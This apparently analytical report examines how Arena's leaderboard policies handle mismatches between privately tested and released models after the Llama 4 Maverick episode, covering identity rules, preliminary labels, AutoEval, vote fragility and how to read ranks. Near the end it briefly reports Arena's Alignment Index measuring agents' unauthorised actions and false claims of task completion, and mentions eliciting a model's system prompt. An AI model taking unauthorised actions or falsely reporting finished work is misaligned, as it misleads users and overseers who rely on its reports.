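Everyday use is harder to measure. Meta could randomly assign users of its AI assistant to one variant or the other for several weeks. Willison (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is guided by the value people report and by their "revealed preferences", meaning what they choose to do. Time spent in the app would be a poor guide, since flattery and long-windedness could both increase it. Better measures would be whether users completed their task, had to repeat a request, or later found an answer was wrong.

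If the chat-tuned variant won more votes than the released model, matched it on the tasks and helped more people in everyday use, Arena would be right that the tuning had improved it. If it did better only in the votes, the tuning would have made conversations more pleasant, which some users might reasonably want. If it did worse on the tasks or in everyday use, Meta would have gained its higher rank by making the model worse for users.

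## Do the rules now make the ranked model the released one?

The rules only partly ensure that the ranked model is the released one. If Arena lists a model before its public release, the developer must now confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Models that reach the leaderboard in other ways need no such confirmation, and Arena has not explained how it would detect a difference.

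In the statement on Maverick that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena promised to update its policies. It has since rewritten them several times.

### Five versions of the policy

| Version | Models Arena could list | Private testing | What happened at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (text of 31 May 2024) | Models with open weights, a public API or a public service | Unreleased models under anonymous labels; no mention of several variants | Arena treated the model as a released one |
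| Mid-2025 | The same | Several variants expressly allowed | The same |
| 8 September 2025 | The same | The same | Arena marked the score preliminary until it had enough fresh votes |
| 30 April 2026 | The same, plus early releases on Arena | The same | The same, plus an identity rule for early releases |
| October 2026 | The same four routes, but only for developers' own models, available worldwide | The same | The same |

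Under all five versions, Arena shared a private test's score only with the developer. The first two also limited the accompanying data to samples of up to 20% of the votes. Since September 2025, Arena has promised developers conversation data from these tests without stating a limit.

The 2024 policy already restricted the leaderboard to models that third parties could use. If a developer released a model during a private test, LMSYS would immediately treat it as a released model. This rule assumed that the released model was the one tested. LMSYS did not say how it would check this or what it would do if the two differed.

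In mid-2025 LMArena came closer to requiring a fixed model. It required outside companies that offered access to other developers' models to keep their service unchanged while it was listed. This requirement didn't apply to developers serving their own models, and LMArena dropped it in the September version of its rules.

### The identity rule

The rule closest to the Maverick problem is in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the version of 30 April. It lets a developer have a model ranked before releasing it elsewhere, on four conditions:

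- Users can talk to the model in Arena's Direct Chat, where they choose a model by name.
- The developer publicly commits to a general release within two weeks of the score's publication.
- The developer confirms in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release.
- Arena keeps access to the model for at least 30 days.

If the developer misses the deadline, withdraws access too soon or releases a different model, Arena removes the entry until it has evaluated the model again under the policy.

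Arena introduced the rule between 8 and 13 months after the Maverick launch. On 17 December 2025, its website still showed the September policy, which included neither the early-release route nor the identity condition. Arena's changelog does not say when the rule took effect.

The written confirmation applies only to early releases. If a developer tests a variant privately and then releases a model through its API, the policy doesn't require the developer to confirm that the two are the same. Arena clearly means to list the variant that the developer released, since its FAQ describes adding "that particular model's score" to the leaderboard. But Cohere's complaint that nothing guaranteed a match still partly applies here.

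The rule would probably have applied to Maverick. The experimental variant had no public weights and, as far as Meta has disclosed, no public service, so Arena could have listed it only as an early release. Meta would have had to confirm in writing that it planned to release that variant. Once Meta published different weights, Arena would have had to remove the variant's score of 1,417.

Meta could have avoided this by putting the experimental variant into its Meta AI assistant. In the October 2026 policy, Arena gives Meta AI as an example of a public service that qualifies a model for the leaderboard. A model needs only one qualifying form of release, and Arena does not require a developer to offer the same variant in its app, API and downloadable weights. The experimental Maverick could then have kept its place while people downloaded a different model with nearly the same name. The rules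 also don't restrict how a developer uses a score in its advertising.

Arena also does not define "identical". Two services can run the same weights with different system prompts or reasoning settings, or one can use compressed weights to save memory. Users may notice any of these differences. The rule could be read to cover all of them or only differences in the weights.

### Who chooses the system prompt

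System prompts show why the definition matters. In September 2025, LMArena stated that a developer could choose the system prompt used to evaluate a public model. The April 2026 policy kept that sentence, but the October version does not include it.

It is unclear whether the practice ended. The October policy does not forbid it, and the changelog records no change to it. The policy does not mention system prompts, but neither did the versions from 2024 and mid-2025, so the omission is poor evidence of a ban.

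A developer could use the prompt to ask for warm, detailed answers with plenty of formatting. Someone who used the same model through an API without that prompt might get shorter, plainer answers than the voters saw. The leaderboard entry would then not describe the model as that person used it, even though the weights matched. Arena could largely solve this by publishing the prompt beside the score.

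### The preliminary label

Before the dispute, Arena listed a privately tested model once it had received 2,000 votes since the start of testing. All of those votes could therefore have been cast while the developer was still choosing between variants.

In its reply to the critics, LMArena proposed marking such scores as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 more votes after its release. The label would apply only if a company had privately tested more than ten models in parallel. By the critics' count for the main leaderboard, only Meta exceeded that number between January and March 2025. Google had exactly ten variants, so the label would not have applied to it.

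The rule Arena adopted is broader but less precise. According to its changelog, Arena introduced the "preliminary" label on 18 September 2025. The label applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, even if the developer entered only one variant. But it stays until Arena has "enough" fresh votes, and Arena does not say how many that is.

A fixed threshold of 2,000 fresh votes would not have removed all the luck from a selected variant's score. In the earlier example of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the winner would still have about 8 of the 13 points it gained by luck after 2,000 fresh votes. "Enough" could be stricter or looser than that threshold.

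Arena explains the label by saying that scores may shift as prompts and votes change after launch. That is true, but it omits the effect of choosing among tested variants. The label is the same whether the developer tested one variant or 27, so readers cannot tell how cautiously to treat a score.

The label is even less useful if the released model is a different variant, because old votes can keep the score too high for a long time. Suppose Arena had collected 3,000 votes on a variant with a true score of 1,417, then added 3,000 on a released model with a true score of 1,273. The combined score would be about 1,345, or 72 points too high for the released model. After 9,000 fresh votes, it would still be about 36 points too high. To correct the score fully, Arena would have to discard the old votes.

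Arena did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes cast on or after July 1. The changelog gives no reason for the cut-off.

Some scores now appear before anyone has voted on the model. They come from a system called AutoEval, which launched on 30 July 2026 according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. AutoEval has the new model answer real prompts from battles. A reward model, which is an AI model trained to predict the answers people prefer, then estimates how likely each answer is to beat another model's. Arena combines these automated votes with human votes on other models to calculate a score. It labels the score "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted on the model.

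Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026 and found a correlation of more than 0.98 between its ranking and the ranking from human votes. But an early score from either method may not hold for the released model if the developer later releases a different variant.

### The critics' recommendations and the present rules

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations in 2025. By October 2026, Arena had fully adopted one.

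| Recommendation | Arena's rule in October 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every tested variant's score permanently | Only the developer receives the scores of private tests | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity | No |
| Retire proprietary, open-weight and open-source models at equal rates | Arena may retire models for several reasons, with no equal rates | No |
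| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty | Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments | Partly |
| Publish a complete list of retired models | Arena records all models retired from battles in a public list | Yes |

The list of retired models, which dates from June 2025, addresses the complaint that models disappeared without notice, but it does not make the retirements even-handed. Arena may retire a model if it is no longer accessible, if it has a newer version, or if several developers offer cheaper models with higher scores. Each reason could be sensible in a particular case and still affect one group of models more than another.

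Sampling has changed more. Under the September 2025 policy, a public model appeared more often if its score was high or uncertain. By April 2026, Arena described sampling as typically uniform, with adjustments such as extra battles for new or leading models. The October version still allows adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" but no longer gives those examples.

Uniform sampling is fairer to small developers because a high score no longer automatically brings more battles and more data. In one statistical respect, though, it is further from the critics' proposal than the September rule was, because the critics wanted extra battles where the results were most uncertain, and uniform sampling also uses votes on models with well-established scores.

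Outsiders would need complete battle counts to see how often Arena makes exceptions. In mid-2025, Arena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from 1 July. In later versions of the policy, it promises to publish only a fraction of its data, which may or may not include every vote.

Arena does limit private testing as a whole. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore supply no more than 40% of the answers in battles:

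maximum share = 80% of battles × 1 of 2 answers = 40%

This protects public models from being crowded out, but it does not stop one developer from testing dozens of variants.

Private testing also has the advantage that a developer can withdraw an unreleased variant at any time. Since April 2026 at the latest, Arena has refused to stop testing a public model once the test has begun, so the developer must accept the score even if it is disappointing.

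AutoEval makes a limit on private variants less effective than it would have been in 2025. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the best models from a large pool before testing them with human voters. A developer could screen 100 variants this way, enter the best three in battles, and still comply with the critics' suggested limit of three. The developer would also have to disclose the automated tests to show how much selection had taken place.

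### The case for keeping private scores private

People use a leaderboard to choose between models they can get. A score for an unavailable variant does not help them and can mislead them, as Maverick's did. If Arena published every private score on the main list, it would add many more such entries. Putting those scores in a separate archive would avoid this problem.

A journalist or competitor might also misread a private score, treating a low result from about 1,000 votes as a verdict on the coming product. Competitors could learn from the scores which kinds of tuning had worked. Publishing every failure would discourage the experiments that LMArena wants companies to run under codenames. None of these concerns justifies hiding how many variants a developer tested.

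Arena has also argued that its policy prevents developers from reporting only their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," it wrote in a reply that Willison quoted. Willison was disappointed because he thought Arena had skipped over a point in the critics' paper. If Arena enforces the policy, a developer cannot publish one variant's score and release another. But the developer can still test several variants and release the one that scores highest, so the policy does not prevent best-of-N selection.

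A compromise would be to publish anonymous scores some time after the launch. Arena's policies of 2024 and mid-2025 provided for releasing votes on unlisted models under the label "anonymous", but the September 2025 policy no longer did. Each variant would need its own code, because a single label would mix the votes for all unlisted models together. Researchers could then calculate the scores and see how widely they varied, without learning what the developer had changed.

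### How to detect a mismatch

Outsiders caught the Maverick mismatch because they could run the released weights. With a closed model, Arena and the public can only send requests to the developer's service and infer from the answers which variant produced them.

Arena could start by comparing the model's scores from votes cast before and after the release, which would quickly reveal a large mismatch but not a small one. With 3,000 votes from before the release and only 100 from afterwards, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 35 points. A drop of 144 points, about four standard errors, would be obvious, but a drop of 20 would not. With 3,000 votes in each period, a 20-point drop would start to be detectable, but some of it could come from selection bias fading, even if the model hadn't changed.

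AutoEval would be faster. Arena could run the same prompts through the tested variant and the public service, then compare their scores. In its own trials on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model in every pair more than 15 points apart, and in over 90% of pairs more than 10 points apart. Arena has not announced that it uses the system to check identity. The comparison would also miss differences in accuracy between variants that people like equally.

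Comparing the two variants' answers would reveal differences that can't be seen in a score. Findeis and colleagues found that the experimental Maverick gave the longer answer in at least 97% of pairs, so 20 prompts would have been enough to suggest that the variants differed. If they had been the same model with the same settings, each would have given the longer answer about half the time, and the chance of a particular one doing so at least 19 times out of 20 would have been about 1 in 50,000.

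Under the early-release rule, outsiders can also make this comparison by saving a model's answers in Direct Chat before the release and sending the same prompts to the public service afterwards. They would have to act quickly, since Arena (2026) warns that it may remove models from that mode. They would also need to know the settings, because a different system prompt could make the same weights look like another model.

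For a reliable check, Arena should buy access to the public service through an ordinary customer account. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to cheat could recognise Arena's account and answer its requests with a better variant.

### Enforcement so far

The version of Arena's changelog stored in October 2026 covers July 2025 to 26 October 2026. It does not list any model as removed for differing between its tested and released versions. Developers may have complied with the rules, or Arena may have missed a mismatch. Arena may also have recorded a removal elsewhere, because the changelog refers readers to a separate list on GitHub for retired models.

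The changelog lists two removals in June 2026 without giving reasons. On 18 June, Arena removed Meta's Muse Spark from its coding leaderboard. On 24 June, it removed Qwen3.7 Plus Preview from the vision leaderboard and added Qwen3.7 Plus, which looks like an ordinary replacement. Neither entry is evidence that anyone broke the identity rule.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the changelog how a model qualified for the leaderboard. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five Amazon models with "nova-experimental-chat" in their names to the text leaderboard. The word "experimental" had already misled readers about Maverick. Amazon may have offered all five models to the public, but the changelog does not show whether they had a public API, a public service or some other form of access.

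Arena has a financial reason to avoid confrontations with developers. In its funding announcement, LMArena (2026) reported earning revenue from paid evaluations for AI labs and other businesses, at a rate of more than $30 million a year by December 2025. It listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. Removing a customer's model in its launch week could put some of that income at risk. But another case like Maverick would damage the trust that income depends on.

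When LMArena announced its paid service in *New Product*, it pledged to evaluate all models with the same method and without preferential treatment. The pledge covers how LMArena collects and counts votes, but not how it investigates a suspected mismatch between the ranked model and the released one.

The penalty for breaking the identity rule is mild, because the developer loses its entry only until Arena has evaluated the public model. By then, the original score may have been on the leaderboard for two weeks before the release, plus however long Arena took afterwards to notice the difference. News reports and advertisements from that period would still show the old rank.

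## What a rank says about the model a user will run

A leaderboard entry can differ from the model a user runs even if the developer made no special variant for Arena. The developer may update a model without renaming it, or the user may run it at a lower reasoning setting than the one Arena's voters rated. Anyone choosing a model therefore has to find out which version voters rated before considering its rank.

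### How an entry can differ from the product

The exact name can matter a great deal, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" is an alias for whichever version ChatGPT is using. OpenAI also sells dated versions, which are meant to stay fixed. Willison (2025), in *12 posts tagged “lm-arena”*, noted that the alias cost $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for regular GPT-4o. He also called it risky to build software on because it tended to change without warning. In March 2025, an updated version took second place on Arena.

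On 18 November 2026, Arena ranked that version, "ChatGPT-4o Latest (20250326)", 95th with 1,443 points, and the dated August 2024 version of GPT-4o 246th with 1,336. At those scores, users would prefer the March version in about 65% of battles. Someone who read in March 2025 that GPT-4o was second and then bought the cheaper August version got a clearly less popular model. The date in Arena's label matters too, because the alias pointed to the March version only until OpenAI's next update.

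Arena can also reassign a name from one model to another. On 2 March 2026, it renamed an older image model from "grok-imagine-image" to "grok-imagine-image (20260207)" and gave the undated name to the latest version. Anyone who had recorded the older model's score under the undated name would then have found a different model listed there.

The votes behind a score can also change while the model's name stays the same. Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on the code, vision, document and search leaderboards to votes from 1 July 2026 onwards. Its announcement did not include the text leaderboard. Arena gave no reason for the reset, so it is not evidence that Anthropic had changed the model.

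Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In Arena's 18 November table, GPT-5.1 had 1,455 points at high effort and 1,438 in the entry without that setting. The 17-point gap put the entries 29 ranks apart, but it corresponds to a win rate of only 52.4% for the higher one. More reasoning does not always raise a model's score, since Grok 4 Fast had 1,405 points with reasoning and 1,418 without it.

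Effort labels can change within days. Arena listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon at "High" with 1,518 points on 18 November and at "xHigh" with 1,512 four days later. Arena may have corrected a label or replaced the entry, so a reader needs the date as well as the name to know which score applied.

The software around a model can also affect its results. Several OpenAI entries on Arena's coding leaderboard have the label "codex-harness". A harness is the program that gives a model files and tools, runs its commands and returns the results, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool. Arena's changelog doesn't define the label, but it presumably means the model ran inside Codex. Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol with this label on 10 July 2026 and without it on 31 July. A programmer who uses the model in a different tool can't assume that the first entry's score applies.

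System prompts can make a large difference too, and Arena sometimes writes them itself. In December 2024, Willison tried Arena's new web development leaderboard and asked for a page built without React, a popular programming library. Both models used React anyway. He then got them to display their system prompt, which told them to act as expert React engineers and return only React code. The same models, used through an API without that prompt, would probably follow the request more closely. Arena has since split this leaderboard into categories for React and plain HTML.

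Finally, a hosting company may run a model differently than its developer does. In August 2026, Arena changed the scores of two Cosmos3 image entries, which had been on the leaderboard since June, to reflect the models' native endpoints instead of the hosting service fal.ai. An entry can also combine votes from two services. In October 2025, Arena began to filter out rare battles in which a model faced itself, which happened when Arena briefly served the model from two endpoints at once.

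Such differences don't always matter. Arena lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B twice, once with its parameters stored as 16-bit numbers and once compressed to 8 bits. On 18 November 2026 the entries had 1,336 and 1,334 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Readers can tell from the votes that compression did so little harm only because Arena lists both versions.

### How to read a rank

The order of the checks matters because a score for the wrong version is of little use, however precise it is.

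1. **Match the exact name.** Compare the version, date, effort level and any software label with the model that will actually run. Arena requires a newly launched model's API to stay available for only 30 days, so some entries may outlast the product.
2. **Look for the preliminary label.** While it is there, part of the score may still be luck from choosing among variants.
3. **Read the rank spread.** Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, even if their raw ranks differ.
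4. **Compare the scores with and without style control.** Since the adjustment shifts every model's score, the useful comparison is with the same competitors under both methods. Not every leaderboard uses the adjustment by default. In August 2025, Arena turned it off for search because style affected those votes differently.
5. **Turn the gap into a win rate** with the Bradley-Terry formula.
6. **Check independent tests of the released version.** The most useful ones resemble the work the user has in mind and use the same settings.

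The figures below apply these checks to the released Maverick and to Muse Wonder, a newer Meta model. The scores with style control are from Arena's table of 18 November 2026, and those without it from Arena's table of 27 October.

| | Released Maverick | Muse Wonder (Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, November | 39,386 | 12,696 |
| Score with style control | 1,327 ± 4 | 1,511 ± 6 |
| Rank spread with style control | 243 to 270 | 1 to 8 |
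| Score without style control | 1,287 ± 4 | 1,501 ± 8 |
| Rank without style control | 263rd | 7th |
| Expected wins against the top entry, with style control | 24% | 48% |

### The released Maverick

Arena lists the model users can run as "Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E Instruct", and ranked it 260th of 427 models on 22 November 2026. A user who runs the model through a hosting company should still ask whether the company has compressed the weights or added a system prompt.

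Arena added this entry after Meta had released the weights and has since collected nearly 40,000 votes on it, so the preliminary label is not a concern. The confidence intervals still allow any rank from 243rd to 270th.

Maverick has fallen more than 200 places since April 2025, though the downloaded weights have not changed. Newer models have entered above it, and Arena has revised its calculation several times. Because of those revisions, Maverick's present score of 1,327 is not directly comparable with the scores from the launch.

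Style control barely changes Maverick's general position, but it can reverse a close comparison. Maverick was nine points behind the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with style control and four points ahead without it, though the four-point lead is within the margin of error. Gemini 2.0 Flash led Maverick by 33 points with style control and 67 without.

With style control, these gaps mean Maverick should win about 49% of its battles against that GPT-4o and 45% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meta claimed at launch that Maverick beat both models on a wide range of tests. The win rates are consistent with that claim, because a model can solve more test problems and still be slightly less popular in conversation.

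Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks models on an index that combines many tests and does not depend on votes. Its results page, *Llama 4 Maverick*, lists the model as 15th of the 101 tracked at its release, which is respectable but well below second. By December 2026, Maverick was 160th of 248, level with DeepSeek V3 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

The separate results are more useful than the index for choosing a model. Maverick answered 67% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, compared with 66% for an OpenAI model from the same month. But on Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in several programming languages, Maverick scored 16% and the OpenAI model 32%. Maverick was therefore competitive for science questions but a poor choice for editing code, and a user could not have learned either from its Arena rank.

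### Muse Wonder, a current entry

Muse Wonder (Max) was close to the top of the text leaderboard on 22 November 2026, with 1,512 points. It was level with Gemini 4 Neon and behind two other Google models.

"Max" refers to the level of reasoning, so the score may not apply to someone who uses a lower setting. In October 2026, Arena added Muse Wonder (Max) to its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and six days later it added "Muse Wonder Full (Max)" to the same leaderboard. The changelog does not explain the word "Full", so users cannot tell from it whether the two entries are the same model.

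Suppose that the entry is marked preliminary, that 3,000 of its 12,696 votes were cast before the release, and that Meta chose the luckiest of 27 equally good variants. About three of the roughly 13 points gained by luck would remain. That would hardly affect a buyer's decision, but it could change the order of models this close together.

Muse Wonder's rank spread runs from first to eighth and overlaps with that of the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, so Arena counts the two as tied under its rule. A direct comparison suggests a small real difference, since the gap was 15 points with a margin of error of about 12. Even so, Muse Wonder should win about 48% of battles against the leader.

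Muse Wonder ranked seventh in the October table, without style control, and third in the November table, with it. The tables are three weeks apart, so new votes may explain some of the change. These rankings don't suggest that long or heavily formatted answers put Muse Wonder near the top, though warmth or flattery could still have helped. The experimental Maverick, by contrast, lost places when Arena applied style control.

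Price may matter more than the remaining gap. Arena put the median cost of a task at $0.10 for Muse Wonder and $0.01 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had 1,481 points. Muse Wonder costs ten times as much and should win about 54% of battles between them. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on the task, and a company that answers millions of routine questions may well decide it isn't.

The overall rank can also hide differences between subjects. Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's creative writing list but was only eighth overall. Muse Wonder was twelfth in creative writing with 1,488 points, 37 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. A novelist choosing between the two by overall rank would probably pick the wrong one.

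For the last check, a user would need independent tests of Muse Wonder at the same effort level. Results for an earlier Meta model can't replace those tests. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, lost many points when Arena gave factual accuracy more weight, but Muse Wonder may be more or less accurate than that model.

### How two votes changed first place

First place, the rank developers most like to advertise, can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research found that removing two of 57,477 votes from an Arena dataset changed the top model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

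Both of the removed votes were surprising defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, then ranked 43rd, and the other to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, then ranked 45th. An AI judge rated both votes as untypical of what most users would prefer. They could still be valid, since the weaker model may have given a better answer, but the voters may also have clicked the wrong button.

Testing every possible combination of votes would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation to find the votes with the most influence on the ranking. They then removed those votes and recalculated it exactly. The method takes less than three minutes on a laptop for 50,000 votes.

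Surprising results have the most influence because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts a score according to the difference between the expected and actual result. For a model that mostly faces opponents of similar strength, removing one defeat raises its score by roughly

change in score ≈ 695 × p / n

where p is the probability that the model would win that battle and n is its total number of battles. A defeat by an equal has a p of 0.5, while a defeat by a model rated 400 points lower has a p of 0.91. With 10,000 battles, removing the second kind of defeat would add only about 0.06 points. Two such votes can change first place only if the leading models are almost exactly level.

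Later votes confirm that the two GPT-4 previews were close. In November 2026, both had a score of 1,313, each with more than 93,000 votes. A user had no good reason to expect the one that ranked higher in the older dataset to be better.

The Decoder reports a similar result for other leaderboards. Removing 28 of 29,845 votes changed the top model on Arena's vision leaderboard, and removing 61 of 24,469 changed it on the search leaderboard. Outside chatbot rankings, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking of historical NBA results.

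MT-Bench was more stable, since the researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgments (2.7%) to change which model ranked first. They attributed this to its 80 carefully written questions and expert judges. A wider gap between the top two models would also make first place harder to change, so the percentage alone does not measure the quality of the judgments.

At the top of the November 2026 table, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by four points, which was more than the gap between the GPT-4 previews but still small. Carbon had 4,273 votes. By the same approximation, removing about 50 of its wins against equally strong models would have eliminated its lead, so its first place should be treated with caution even if no manipulation is suspected.

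The study does not show that two votes could reverse a large gap. If the two Maverick variants had met in 3,000 decisive battles, the 144-point gap reported in April 2025 implies that the experimental variant would have won about 2,088 and lost 912. Someone would have to delete 1,176 of those wins, or 39% of all the votes, to make the two level.

The researchers also chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two random votes would almost never matter. Their result is a good reason to ignore a tiny lead, but not to dismiss the difference between a model in the top ten and one in 260th place.

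### What a rank cannot show

Even if the leaderboard entry and the released model are identical, a rank provides little information about safety. Most users don't ask for dangerous instructions or check how a model handles private data, and those who do ask for something harmful may vote for the model that helps them.

Arena has begun to measure some of this separately. On 8 October 2026, it launched an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions of models working as agents to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have completed a task. This is closer to a safety test than a preference vote, but it covers work with tools, so it cannot show how a model would answer a dangerous question in an ordinary chat.

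A measure of behaviour can also be flawed. Until September 2026, Arena's steerability score for agents was based only on whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to succeed, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena now counts every turn it can judge. A model's position could change because the definition improved, even if the model stayed the same.

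Accuracy also needs to be measured separately, especially where users cannot easily check an answer. A patient may prefer a clear, reassuring explanation of a test result to a correct one full of qualifications.

The votes also come from an uneven mix of tasks. On 22 November 2026, Arena had 3.1 million text votes in its software and IT category, a third of the total. When Arena introduced its category for expert-level questions in November 2025, only 5.5% of prompts qualified. So a model that excels at specialist work may gain little in the overall score.

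Category rankings help users with unusual needs because they cover more relevant tasks, but they are less precise than the overall ranking because they use fewer votes. If 5.5% of Muse Wonder's votes came from expert prompts, it would have about 700 votes in that category, and its score there would be uncertain by about ±26 points. In one narrower category, where the model had 1,945 votes, Arena gave it a rank spread of 1 to 26.

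A user can fill some of this gap with a private trial, running typical requests through two models and comparing the answers without seeing the models' names. With 50 comparisons, the win rate would be uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a model that wins 70% of the time. Confirming an advantage as small as 52% to 48% would take about 2,400 comparisons, and few users would benefit from knowing about such a small difference.

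### Why the released model needs its own test

Developers often keep training a model after a promising test. They may shorten its answers to save money, make it refuse more harmful requests or correct a weakness in another language. Any of these changes can affect how people vote:

released model's score = tested variant's score + effect of later changes

Votes on the tested variant measure only the first part, no matter how many votes are collected. The second part could be positive or negative. Suppose the variant scores 30 points more than the previous model, and later changes lower the score by 40 points. Users would then like the released model less than the previous one, even though the variant's 30-point gain was real.

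GPT-4 dropped 49 points between OpenAI's two 2023 versions, so losses of that size do occur. A shared name or base model may give a developer reason to hope that a gain will last, but it does not show how much of the gain remains.

In March 2025, OpenAI updated "chatgpt-4o-latest", which took second place on LMArena. Willison noted that OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model in the coming weeks. The votes were good evidence about the version behind the alias that week. They gave a company waiting for the dated model a reason to try it, but the company would still need to test that model.
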